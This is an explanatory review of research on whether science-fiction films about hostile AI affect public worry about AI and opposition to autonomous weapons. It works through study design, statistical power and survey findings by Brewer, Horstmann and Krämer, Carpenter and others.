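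Researchers usually report the standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If worry on a 100-point scale has a standard deviation of 25 points, a d of 0.2 is five points. For an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2 at the usual significance threshold, a study needs about 393 people in each group. For a d of 0.1 it needs about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. With only 50 people in each group and a true d of 0.2, the chance of a significant result is about one in six. To be significant, a result in a study that small needs a measured d of at least about 0.4, twice the true value, so striking findings from small experiments are often exaggerated.

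Testing whether a film affects some viewers more than others, which researchers call an interaction, takes far more people than testing whether it has an overall effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the estimate of the interaction has twice the standard error (its typical random error) of the estimate of the overall effect. The interaction can also reasonably be expected to be about half as large as the overall effect. Detecting an effect half as large with twice the standard error takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study that needed 786 people to detect an overall d of 0.2 would need about 12,600 to show that the film worked better on, for example, people who had never used a chatbot.

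A complete reversal is easier to find. If a film raised worry by 0.2 in half the audience and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, the gap between the halves would be 0.4, so 786 people would be enough to detect it. But the researchers would have to know beforehand who belonged to which half. If they tried one characteristic after another until a difference appeared, they would eventually find one by chance.

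Participants who watch a killer-robot film and then answer ten questions about dangerous AI can also easily guess what the researchers want. Some may oblige by sounding worried, and others may refuse on principle. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Researchers can reduce it by hiding the AI questions among others, or by asking them days later in a survey that seems unrelated.

The delay also shows whether the effect lasts. A viewer who leaves a film tense and thinking about robots may answer differently that evening but not a month later. If d fell from 0.2 on the day to 0.1 a month later, the study would need 1,570 people per group at the later date to detect the effect. If 30% dropped out in between, it would have to start with about 2,240 per group. Most of the public debate concerns lasting beliefs, so a result measured five minutes after the film is weak evidence for either side.

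Finally, an experiment with one film shows only what one more film does, because adults have usually seen plenty of fictional robots already. If each of 20 films permanently raised worry by 0.01 standard deviations, together they would add 0.2, but an experiment with a single film would need about 157,000 people per group to detect that film's effect. Nor can a film's immediate effect simply be multiplied by the number of films seen. Twenty films that each had an immediate effect of 0.2 would not make someone four standard deviations more worried, because the effects fade and later films repeat what earlier ones showed.

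Rossmann and Brosius favour a partial solution, the sequential experiment, in which participants watch related material over several sessions. In one such experiment, schoolchildren watched talk-show extracts about homosexuality and other topics, while a comparison group watched extracts on different subjects. A week after the last session, the first group gave higher estimates of the proportion of homosexual people and held more liberal attitudes. The design lets researchers vary the number of films as well as their content. But it is expensive, participants drop out, and researchers cannot control what they watch at home.

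### Question order and release dates

A much cheaper experiment changes only the order of a questionnaire. A random half of respondents answer questions about *The Terminator* before the questions about AI, and the other half answer the AI questions first. If the first half give more alarmed answers about AI, then reminding people of the film changes what they say. SQS could have measured the effect of its reminder about killer-robot films by leaving it out for half of its respondents.

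This experiment shows whether thinking about a film affects an answer, but not whether the film created the belief. A reminder might bring out a worry that came from the news, and it may not affect people who already think of *The Terminator* whenever anyone mentions AI. Changing the instructions can reveal more. L. J. Shrum told one group to answer quickly, told another to think carefully, and gave a third no instructions. In the quick and uninstructed groups, people who watched more television gave answers closer to what television shows, but this link did not appear in the group that thought carefully. A similar study of AI could show whether films affect considered judgements or only first reactions.

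A new film also creates a natural experiment. If a polling company interviews people every week, researchers can compare those interviewed just before the release with those interviewed just after. Respondents don't choose their interview date because of the film, so the two groups should be similar. Unlike an experiment in a viewing room, this method also captures what people pick up from trailers, news stories and conversations.

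But most people don't see any given film. If 5% of the public saw it in the first month and it raised their worry by 0.2, the public average would rise by only 0.01, and the pollster would again need about 157,000 interviews before the release and as many after it to detect the change. Other events can also affect worry at the same time. *M3GAN*, a film about a murderous robot doll, reached American cinemas in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, so a rise in worry that month could have come from either.

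Researchers can deal with such coincidences if a film or channel arrives in different places at different times. In the 1970s, researchers compared three Canadian communities, nicknamed Notel, Unitel and Multitel, before and after new television channels arrived. They found strong effects on children's ideas about gender roles but few signs of change in adults' attitudes generally. Rossmann and Brosius expect such opportunities to disappear as new media reach the whole world at once, but some films still open months apart in different countries. They also describe tracking media content and public beliefs over time to see which changes first. This method needs more than 20 measurements, which would take an annual survey over two decades.

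### The best feasible study

The best study a well-funded team could realistically run would be an experiment within an existing panel recruited through random selection. The team would randomly assign members to watch four films at home over a month. One group would get films with hostile AIs, another films with friendly ones, and a third equally gripping films with no AI. Streaming records would show who had actually watched. The team could later ask participants which films they had seen and check their answers against the records. *Manipulated vs. measured* compared assigned and self-reported exposure to news in this way.

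The team would ask participants separate questions about how likely an AI disaster was, how bad it would be, how soon it would come, how worried they were, and which policies they supported. It would ask these before the films, a week after the last one and three months later, in a general survey that covered other subjects. To test the dismissal effect, all participants would read the same scientist's warning about AI at the end and say how seriously they took it. The team would also publish its predictions beforehand and record which AI films each person had already seen.

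Such a study would be large. Suppose the films changed beliefs by 0.1 among people who watched them, but only 80% of participants did. People who finish their films differ from people who don't, so the team should compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they watched, which reduces the difference to 0.08. The study would then need about 2,450 people in each group at the last survey, or about 9,800 in total at the start if a quarter dropped out. At two hours a film, that is roughly 78,000 hours of viewing. Paying people £10 an hour to watch would cost nearly £800,000 before any other expense.

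Even then, the participants would be adults who grew up with fictional killer robots. To study how growing up with such films affects beliefs, a team would have to recruit children of about eleven, log what they watched and question them every year until adulthood. The team could not choose the children's films for all those years, so self-selection would again be a problem.

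## Are people who watch more science fiction more worried about AI?

Survey results differ. In one survey, Americans who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI. In another, older people who remembered more robot films were less anxious about robots. The most informative survey, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), found almost no relationship either way. It questioned 1,936 American adults online between 17 and 27 March 2020, and 1,205 of them again between 21 September and 2 October, both more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

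The respondents came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the National Opinion Research Center maintains to represent the US population. The team surveyed the same people twice, so it could test whether those who watched more science fiction in the spring had changed their views of AI by the autumn.

### What Americans thought of first

In the first round, the team asked respondents what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Two coders independently sorted the typed answers into categories, and could put an answer in more than one.

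| Category | Share of respondents | Most common answers (number of people) |
|---|---|---|
| General science and technology | 48% | Robots (554), computers (245) |
| Danger | 13% | AI taking over or ending the world (56), surveillance (39), job losses (38) |
| Science fiction | 11% | *The Terminator* or Skynet (35), *I, Robot* (15), *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (12) |
| Particular products and uses | 9% | Alexa (45), Siri (30), self-driving vehicles (22) |
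| Social progress | 9% | AI being helpful (61), a better future (31) |

The danger and progress categories come from research on frames in news coverage, which are storylines that give an issue its meaning. A Pandora's box frame presents a technology as catastrophic or out of control, and a social progress frame presents it as a way to improve life.

Many more people named science fiction in Brewer and colleagues' study (11%) than in *Scary Robots* (2%), probably because Brewer and colleagues asked for a first thought, while Cave and colleagues asked for a description of AI. Similarly, Brondi and colleagues asked 422 young Italians what they associated with the word "robot", and 14.9% wrote "film", according to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI.

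*The Terminator* was the most common fictional answer, but only 35 of 1,936 people (1.8%) gave it. More people said that AI would take over or end the world, and sixteen times as many said "robots".

About 1% of respondents mentioned both science fiction and danger, roughly a tenth of those who mentioned science fiction. Someone who typed only "Terminator" might have been frightened, joking or naming the first AI they could remember, and the coders couldn't tell which. Respondents' views on AI policy give a better idea of how they felt. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who mentioned danger supported AI 0.26 points less than similar people who didn't, and people who mentioned progress supported it 0.39 points more. People who mentioned science fiction supported it only 0.03 points less, well within the margin of error.

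Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction, but Brewer and colleagues misprint the size of this link. They give a coefficient of b = .28 and an odds ratio of 10.02. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of mentioning science fiction are multiplied for each step up in how often a person watches it. In the type of analysis they used, it equals e^b, and e^0.28 is about 1.32, so each step raised the odds by about a third. An odds ratio of 10.02 would make the odds about a thousand times higher for daily viewers than for people who seldom watch. The 10.02 is probably a misplaced Wald statistic, which the team prints beside its odds ratios. That statistic is calculated by dividing b by its standard error and squaring the result, and (0.28 ÷ 0.09)² is about 9.7.

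Among Americans surveyed in March 2020, frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to mention a danger unprompted (coefficient −.10, odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval about 0.77 to 1.06). If viewing raised the odds of mentioning a danger at all, it was probably by no more than about 6% per step. People who followed technology news more closely were more likely to mention danger (odds ratio 1.34 per step) and also more likely to mention progress (1.27).

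These answers are a rough measure of worry. Respondents had one text box and often typed a single word, so someone who was quite worried about AI could easily have written "computers".

### Does viewing predict support for AI?

Brewer and colleagues asked how far respondents supported or opposed developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. They reversed the scores for the ban and averaged the three answers into the 0-to-4 scale. The average in March was 2.53, slightly on the side of support. The researchers did not ask respondents how worried they were or how likely they thought a disaster was.

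To measure exposure, the team asked how often people watched science fiction shows and films. The four possible answers ran from almost daily, through a few times a week and a few times a month, down to anything rarer. The lowest group therefore included both people who watched a film or two every month and people who never watched any. The team didn't ask which films people had seen, so a *Terminator* fan and a *Star Trek* fan could get the same score.

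In the raw figures, science-fiction viewers were more favourable to AI than other people. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), 67% of frequent viewers in the first round of the survey favoured developing AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch the genre. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say that AI would benefit society than harm it. Brewer found this fascinating because films so often portray AI negatively.

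The gap mostly disappeared in a comparison of people who were alike in other ways, including sex, age, education, politics, how much they deferred to scientists and how closely they followed technology news. Each step up in viewing then went with only 0.04 points more support, which was not statistically significant. Men's support for AI was 0.21 points higher than women's, and in Public First's American poll men were also more likely to watch science-fiction films regularly, so sex probably explains part of the raw gap. But if science fiction gets people interested in technology news, and the news makes them keener on AI, comparing people who follow the news equally would hide that part of the films' effect.

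The panel analysis tested whether people's viewing helped to predict their support in the autumn, after accounting for their support in March. It hardly helped, with a coefficient of .02 per step in viewing (standard error .03). The least and most frequent viewers are three steps apart, so the estimated difference between them is 0.06 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.12 to 0.24). At the lower end of that range, daily viewing would have reduced support by about a tenth of a standard deviation over the six months. This is good evidence against a strong alarm effect on support for AI over that period. The equivalent coefficient for following technology news was .10, or about 0.3 points between the least and most frequent followers.

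The panel can't show how films affected people's views of AI before March 2020. If *Terminator 2* made a teenager wary of AI in 1991, her first-round answer already reflected that wariness, and the analysis treated it as her starting point. Only the first-round comparison could pick up such an old effect, and it found viewers, if anything, slightly more favourable to AI. Brewer and colleagues also measured viewing only once, so they couldn't check whether people's views of AI had changed what they watched.

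### Viewers who follow the news and viewers who talk

Brewer and colleagues also found that the link between viewing and support depended on each of two other habits, following technology news and talking about new technology with family, friends or co-workers. The scores below are the team's predictions of autumn support, adjusted for people's support in March.

Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, the predicted score was 2.89 for the most frequent science-fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who seldom or never watched. Among people who rarely followed the news, the two scores were almost the same, 2.40 and 2.33.

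By contrast, people who talked about technology more often had lower predicted scores, especially if they watched a lot of science fiction. Among the most frequent viewers, the predicted score was 1.77 for those who talked about technology nearly every day and 2.65 for those who seldom or never did. Among people who didn't watch science fiction, the scores were 2.48 and 2.59.

Brewer and colleagues had predicted the result for news. They coded 114 American news stories about AI from the months of the survey and found that 55% framed AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. Mostly favourable coverage may have led viewers to take friendly fictional machines seriously and to see killer machines as exaggerated. They had made no prediction for conversation, but suggested afterwards that threatening machines may make better conversation than helpful ones. Both explanations are plausible,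 but they didn't ask people which films they had watched or what they had talked about.

The interactions explain very little of why people differ in their support for AI. Without them, the analysis accounted for 48.5% of the variation in autumn support, mostly because people who supported AI in March still did. Adding the two interactions, and a third between news and conversation, raised this to 49.3%. Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating the interactions.

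The gaps in predicted scores look much bigger than 0.8% because they compare people at the extremes. The average viewing score was just under 1, or a few times a month, so people who both watched science fiction and followed technology news nearly every day must have been a small minority. The team estimated this group's scores by fitting straight lines to the whole sample.

The published scores also leave out what happens when a viewer has both habits. If the least frequent answer to each question counts as 0 and the most frequent as 3, the printed coefficients give the difference in support between the most and least frequent viewers as

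3 × (0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk).

Among people who follow technology news nearly every day but seldom talk about technology, science-fiction viewers are predicted to be more favourable towards AI than similar non-viewers by 3 × (0.02 + 0.18), or 0.60. This matches the published gap between 2.89 and 2.30, which therefore seems to describe this group. For people who do both nearly every day, the difference is 3 × (0.02 + 0.18 − 0.27), or about −0.2, so viewers are predicted to be slightly less favourable than non-viewers. For people with average habits, it is about 0.04. The coefficients are rounded, so these figures are approximate, but they show that among people who follow the news, the link between watching science fiction and favouring AI also depends on how often they talk about technology.

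A sample of about 1,000 is also small for estimating interactions. The two patterns are tentative until someone finds them again in new data.

### Surveys that found more fear

Liang and Lee (2017) found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after controlling for demographic differences such as age and education. According to Pintér, they surveyed a random, nationally representative sample of 1,541 people in the United States in 2015. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how often they watched science fiction on television and in the cinema, and about 26% reported a moderate or high level of fear. Pintér calls the link moderate but gives no coefficient, so it's hard to compare with the typical correlation of about .10 in research on television viewing.

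Liang and Lee asked people directly about fear, so their survey tests the alarm effect better than questions about funding or bans do, though they surveyed people only once. They also examined whether fear of AI was correlated with fear of loneliness, drones and unemployment. Some people are more fearful than others about most things. If those people also watch more science fiction, viewing could be correlated with fear of AI even if no film had frightened anyone. Matching people by age and education would not remove this problem.

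In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) asked people about particular films, which the larger surveys had not done. They recruited 433 adults, mainly through Facebook groups, survey websites and personal messages. The average age was 29 and 71% were women, so the sample doesn't represent any country's population. Participants said which of 16 films and series they had seen and which of 25 robot characters they remembered, and rated how positive or negative each character was. On average they knew seven of the titles.

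Horstmann and Krämer used the ratings to classify nine characters as threatening, including the T-800 from *The Terminator*, HAL 9000 and Ultron, and eight as friendly, including R2-D2, Data and WALL-E. They left out characters with mixed ratings, such as the replicants of *Blade Runner*. The average participant remembered 3.3 threatening robots and 4.3 friendly ones.

People who remembered more threatening robots were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat to humans. Each extra threatening robot they remembered went with a score 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale (standardised coefficient .28). By that estimate, a person who remembered all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than a person who remembered none, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

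Those figures describe a belief about what robots will do. The same people also responded to statements about general anxiety, such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me." Remembering threatening robots did not significantly predict this anxiety (a coefficient of .08). The strongest predictor was enthusiasm for technology, and people with more of it tended to be less anxious (−.32).

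The threat result also has weaknesses. Horstmann and Krämer based their questions about threat on common science-fiction situations, including the statement that robots will try to free themselves from humans. People who know the films may find such a statement more familiar and so more believable, but people who already believe it may also remember the villains better. The researchers first tried to explain both kinds of fear with a single statistical model, but dropped it because it fitted the data badly. The .28 comes from a simpler analysis they ran afterwards. News reports, contact with real robots and knowledge of film robots together explained only 5% of the differences in how much people expected a threat.

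Their survey also supports the idea that fiction makes a technology seem possible. People with more experience of robots, mostly through fiction and reports about real ones, thought that real robots had more abilities. People who thought robots had more abilities were also more likely to expect them in daily life.

### Older adults who remembered more robots

*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) surveyed 379 adults with an average age of 66 and asked them to list up to three films they remembered that featured a robot. People who listed more films were less anxious about robots. In the paper's model, lower anxiety was associated with seeing robots as easier to use and being more willing to adopt one.

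The type of robot mattered less than the researchers had expected. Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* reports that the link seemed to hold even when people remembered robots that were not friendly helpers, and *The Terminator* was among the titles they listed most often. Respondents who remembered human-like robots, or robots they felt sorry for, such as WALL-E, had more positive attitudes.

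We can learn little about AI risk from these results. The researchers wanted to know whether older people would accept robots as carers that fetch water or remind them to take their pills. People may be nervous about operating such a robot without having any opinion on whether AI could threaten humanity, or be happy to use one even though they think AI could.

Counting remembered films is also a strange way to measure exposure. All 379 people listed at least one robot film (160 listed one, 129 two and 90 three), so the survey compares people who could name one with people who could name two or three. Someone who can name three may have a better memory, follow technology more closely or have enjoyed the films more, and any of these could make a person more relaxed about robots.

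### Asking people whether films influenced them

Researchers can also ask people directly whether films shaped their views, without making these comparisons. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India between 18 and 26 March 2025, well after ChatGPT's release. About two-thirds were studying computing and electronics, and the rest humanities or social sciences. Overall, 67.5% agreed that science-fiction films had significantly affected their views of AI.

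A student's statement that *The Terminator* made him more worried about AI proves little, because people can't observe what caused their beliefs. He would have to know how worried he would be if he had never seen the film. He can only judge whether the explanation sounds right, and in a questionnaire about films and AI it probably does. He might also credit a film for a worry that came from the news, or overlook a film that did affect him.

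Twenty-one students said they never watched science-fiction films, but only eight of all 151 students disagreed that such films had affected their views. At least 13 of the students who never watched the films must therefore have agreed or chosen "neutral".

The question doesn't show the direction of any influence either. A student would agree whether *Iron Man* had taught them that AI could be a helpful assistant or *The Matrix* had frightened them. On average, the students were more concerned about unethical use of AI (3.57 on a five-point scale) than about AI escaping human control (2.82), which is closer to a typical film plot. They also agreed more that science-fiction films help people understand and adopt AI (3.62) than that the films make the public afraid (2.64). Negi and colleagues write in their abstract that 67.5% named science fiction as "a primary influence", but the students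 agreed to a weaker statement.

Negi and colleagues asked students how often they watched science fiction and how concerned they were about three risks, but they don't report whether the two were correlated. Comparing frequent viewers with the rest would have been more useful, though with 151 people it could still have missed a link of the usual size, because a correlation would have to be about .16 or larger to be statistically significant.

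The opposite mistake is to explain a group's fear by its viewing habits without measuring those habits. In an Italian survey by Sartori and Bocca, people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people. They attributed this partly to series and films such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. According to Pintér, the survey covered people's awareness, knowledge and emotions, but not what they had watched. Young people differ from older people in many other ways, such as having most of their working lives ahead of them.

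### Why the findings conflict

The four surveys that report a link, or the lack of one, measured different things.

| Study | People | Measure of viewing | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Lee | 1,541 US adults, 2015 | How often they watched science fiction | Fear of autonomous robots and AI | More fear |
| Sundar and colleagues | 379 adults aged 60 to 86, published 2016 | Robot films listed, up to three | Anxiety about robots | Less anxiety |
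| Horstmann and Krämer | 433 online volunteers, published 2019 | Threatening film robots remembered | Expecting robots to threaten humans | More (.28) |
| | | | General anxiety about robots | No clear link (.08) |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,936 US adults, 1,205 of them twice, 2020 | How often they watched science fiction | Support for AI | No overall link (.02) |

Horstmann and Krämer's results are the best clue to why the surveys disagree. People who knew villainous film robots were clearly more likely to believe that real robots would behave like villains, but hardly more likely to find robots frightening in general. The sample, the date and the measure of exposure were the same for both findings, so the difference must come from the questions about fear.

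The other surveys mostly fit this pattern. Liang and Lee asked about autonomous machines, which is close to a film plot, and found more fear among science fiction viewers. Brewer and colleagues asked about AI development, funding and bans, which few films deal with, and found no overall link. Sundar and colleagues asked about robots that older people might use at home. Someone could agree that robots may one day rebel and still want the government to fund AI research and welcome a machine that brings their medication.

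How researchers measure exposure also matters. If they ask how often people watch science fiction, they count Skynet and WALL-E equally, so opposite effects could cancel out. Asking about named characters avoids this. However, *The Hollywood robot syndrome* found that even people who remembered threatening robots were less anxious, which doesn't fit the idea that friendly and threatening robots have opposite effects.

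Enthusiasm for technology may explain that result. In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, people who remembered more friendly robots were significantly less anxious (−.16), but the link shrank to −.11 and was no longer significant at the usual threshold when the researchers accounted for enthusiasm and confidence with technology. At least part of the link therefore reflected the kind of people who remember many friendly robots, rather than reassurance from the robots themselves. The link between remembering threatening robots and expecting a threat didn't shrink (.27 before and .28 after), so enthusiasm for technology doesn't explain it, though a generally fearful temperament still might.

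Pintér concludes from the research that science fiction's effect on the public is complex and depends on context, rather than being linear. That may be right, but it relies partly on taking the two interactions in the American panel at face value. The results also fit a simpler reading, that science-fiction viewers may be somewhat more likely to expect the kinds of danger shown in films, but no more likely than similar people to oppose AI. Viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons in a survey by Young and Carpenter, but those weapons closely resemble their fictional versions.

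All four surveys in the table came before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether these links still hold. Even in 2020, using real AI products was about as strongly linked to people's opinions as watching science fiction was. According to the University of Delaware, 63% of people who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa supported developing AI, compared with 51% of people who didn't. That 12-point gap is the same size as the raw gap between frequent science-fiction viewers and non-viewers. Pintér reports that when Bruckenberger and colleagues introduced people to a real robot, the participants' expectations and fears moved towards what they saw it do.

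## Do killer-robot films explain opposition to autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons are the real technology closest to the machines in *The Terminator*. A US Department of Defense definition quoted in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) describes them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Bächle and Bareis add that fully autonomous weapons, beyond all human control, are still largely a conceptual possibility. Most people therefore have no experience of them, so if killer-robot films shape any opinion about AI, it should be opinion about these weapons.

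### The argument about scare tactics

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations led by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a global treaty to keep humans involved in every decision to kill. Before the launch, Gregory McNeal of *Forbes* accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics" and called the killer-robots meme central to its campaign, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. The blog also quotes the writer Joshua Foust, who argued that the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a war with robots, had taught Americans that machines acting without humans would be humanity's downfall. At a United Nations meeting of governments in Geneva in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who favours autonomous weapons, said that the coalition relied on "pathos" and "hype".

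Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has done most of the research on this dispute. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), she replies that journalists were mentioning *Terminator* in reports on military robots as early as 2007, years before the campaign existed. The campaign's mascot is a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and its reports to governments discuss the laws of war and "meaningful human control". She also points out that audiences like many armed robots, including Data, R2-D2 and the reprogrammed Terminator of the second film. A reader of her blog objected that the good robots may be good only because they fight bad ones, so viewers would still be suspicious of killer robots in general.

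Carpenter attended the Geneva meeting as a consultant to Article 36, an organisation in the coalition, so she is not a neutral observer. But she tested the critics' claims on the public. If the critics are right, hearing the words "killer robots" should make people more opposed to the weapons, and people who have seen the films should be more opposed than people who haven't.

### Does the label frighten people?

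*US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the questions and totals from a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, conducted between 10 and 12 May 2013. Every respondent read that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". YouGov then asked half of them how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous "robotic weapons" in war, and asked the other half the same question with the words "lethal robots" instead. In a second question, YouGov asked half the respondents whether they would support "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons", and the rest whether they would support the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, by name.

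Overall, 55% opposed the weapons (39% strongly), 26% were in favour and 18% weren't sure. Asked about a campaign for a treaty, 53% supported it and 19% opposed it. Carpenter found that the wording had almost no effect on the answers to either question, and that the small differences were within the survey's margin of error.

This is good evidence that the label doesn't explain the opposition. The margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole sample and twice that, about seven points, for a difference between two halves of it. The survey could have missed an effect of five points, but probably not one of fifteen. Even if blander wording had moved 10% of respondents from opposition to support, opponents would still have outnumbered supporters by 45% to 36%.

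This was a weak test, though, because "lethal robots" is only slightly more alarming than "robotic weapons", and the phrase "killer robots" appeared only in the question about the campaign. Both halves of the sample had already read about machines that decide for themselves when to fire, so Carpenter measured what a label adds to a description that is alarming without it. One phrase in a questionnaire is also much less exposure than years of newspaper stories illustrated with metal skeletons. Carpenter also considered whether the phrase might make the subject sound silly, and found no sign of that either.

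The political scientist Michael Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question with extra information about the circumstances. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, as he explains in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Carpenter disputed his methods in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), but Horowitz's result makes it harder to attribute the opposition to an automatic fear learned from films. People who simply dreaded robots would have had little reason to change their answers when they heard about a military need.

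### Do people who have seen the films oppose the weapons more?

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of films in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2018). As they explain on the political science website Good Authority, they showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of them featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. To test for priming, they asked half the sample this question before the ones about autonomous weapons and the other half afterwards. They also compared "killer robots" wording with neutral wording.

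| Comparison | Who decided which group a person was in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" wording or neutral wording | The researchers | No significant difference |
| Film questions before or after the weapons questions | The researchers | No significant difference overall |
| Many science-fiction titles seen, or few | The respondents, by what they had watched | Heavy viewers more opposed |
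| Film questions before or after, among the heaviest viewers only | The researchers decided the order, the respondents their viewing | More opposed if asked about films first |

The first two results are from experiments, in which neither the phrase nor a reminder of the films had a detectable effect on Americans in general. The third is only a correlation, so self-selection could explain it.

Differences in sex, age or education could make heavy viewers more opposed to autonomous weapons even if no film had changed their minds. In Carpenter's 2013 data, women were more likely than men to say they didn't know what they thought about the weapons. Men are more likely to watch science fiction regularly, at least in Public First's American poll, so fans will include more men, fewer undecided people and therefore probably more opponents. Opposition was also related to age, education and interest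 in the news, any of which might be related to how many films a person has seen.

The fourth result is the most interesting because it comes from an experiment and has a plausible explanation. Fans remember many killer robots, and a list of films brings them to mind just before a question about real ones. People who have seen one or two of the films have less to recall. This fits the theory that vivid examples affect judgements when they come to mind easily, and it would explain why a reminder had no effect on the sample as a whole.

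Young and Carpenter call the effect on fans strong, but they describe fans as only a small subset of the population, and their summary doesn't say how many were in the survey. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 respondents counted as fans, so that about 50 answered the film questions first and 50 answered them last. Opposition would then have to differ by about 20 percentage points between the two groups to be statistically significant, so a survey of 1,000 people would be too small to test the finding about fans well.

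The order of the questions could also bias the results, because half the sample reported their viewing after answering the questions about weapons. If expressing alarm about autonomous weapons helps people remember robot films, some people in that half would tick more titles and count as fans, so the fans in the two halves would not be comparable. The bias is probably small for a checklist of famous titles, but it matters more when the group is small.

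Carpenter had also reached a different conclusion earlier. *The SkyNet factor* reported that neither watching films nor being reminded of *The Terminator* had a significant effect on support for the weapons in the May 2013 survey. That survey had the same number of respondents as the 2018 study and the same split between people asked about films first and people asked about them last, so the two articles probably analyse the same answers. If so, the link with heavy viewing was found in a later analysis.

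Carpenter's first analysis focused on whether people had seen *The Terminator*. Most Americans have, so that question could hardly separate fans from everyone else. Counting the titles each person has seen measures exposure better, which is a good reason for the second look. But its finding still needs confirmation in new data.

Even if killer-robot films do make their fans more opposed to autonomous weapons, they explain little of the national opposition. Suppose that fans were a tenth of the population and 20 percentage points more opposed than everyone else, entirely because of the films. The films would then have raised national opposition by two points, from 53% to 55%.

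That calculation leaves out any influence that reached fans and non-fans alike. In his book, the military analyst Paul Scharre wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons if science fiction had not primed them with killer robots (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018). Comparing film fans with other Americans can't answer his question, because the others also know the killer-robot story. Young and Carpenter conclude that the opposition has more to do with legitimate fears about the weapons than with scaremongering. Their data support a narrower claim, that the opposition doesn't depend on the campaign's label or on having watched a lot of science fiction.

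### Reasons in respondents' own words

The 2013 survey also asked people to explain their answers. Only a very small number of opponents wrote about machines rebelling, Carpenter reports on Good Authority, though we might expect that theme if films were behind the opposition. Opponents' most common themes included humanity, moral conscience and harm to civilians. One person wrote, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Others worried that nobody would be accountable for a mistake, that terrorists might hack the weapons, or that a future American government might turn them on its own citizens. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops.

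Members of the military and veterans were even more opposed to autonomous weapons than civilians were. This is hard to attribute to films, because they presumably know more about war than most people and have less need of a film to imagine it.

The comments also contain a lot of fear. Some people called the idea "creepy" or "sick", and one respondent quoted in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* called it "too nightmarish" because it would mean "surrendering all consideration of right and wrong". Carpenter describes the opposition as deeply moral and not a product of hype, but a person can object on moral grounds and also feel horror, and a film could have strengthened that horror.

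The comments can't establish what caused the opposition, but they show that most opponents could give a reason unrelated to a robot uprising. When Carpenter published her first results, from about 500 people, on Duck of Minerva, she warned that the coding was preliminary and that the survey covered only Americans.

### Later surveys

No one seems to have repeated Young and Carpenter's test with a larger sample. More recent experiments have mostly varied the weapon or the situation and measured people's responses. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three such experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how much a system did without human control and measured support for using force, trust in the system and how much people blamed drone operators for civilian deaths. Experiments like these can show what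 people object to, but not where the objection came from.

Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan addressed the question about fiction more directly. In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's book, they surveyed people in India on how familiar they were with four narratives of weaponised AI, drawing on narratives from English-language fiction and non-fiction. Surveys outside the United States are valuable because audiences there may have grown up with different stories about robots. But familiarity with a narrative doesn't show whether someone has seen the films.

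### How campaigners handled the films

Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed key campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Such research can show how people who try to influence the public deal with the films, but not what the public believes.

Campaigners treated science fiction as something they had to manage. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said it had made clear in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, called science fiction "the elephant in the room" and advised campaigners to mention it and then move on to the real world. According to Carpenter, no campaigner brought up *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the formal debate at the Geneva meeting in May 2014, but supporters of the weapons did, to portray the campaigners'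 arguments as hype.

Film references also made the discussions easier. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, an early blog post, Carpenter described popular culture as a "lubricant" among people who work on the same policy. A silly comparison could ease tension in an argument, and jokes about robots gave opponents something in common. She also observed that journalists and independent bloggers, not the campaigners, did most of the science-fiction framing.

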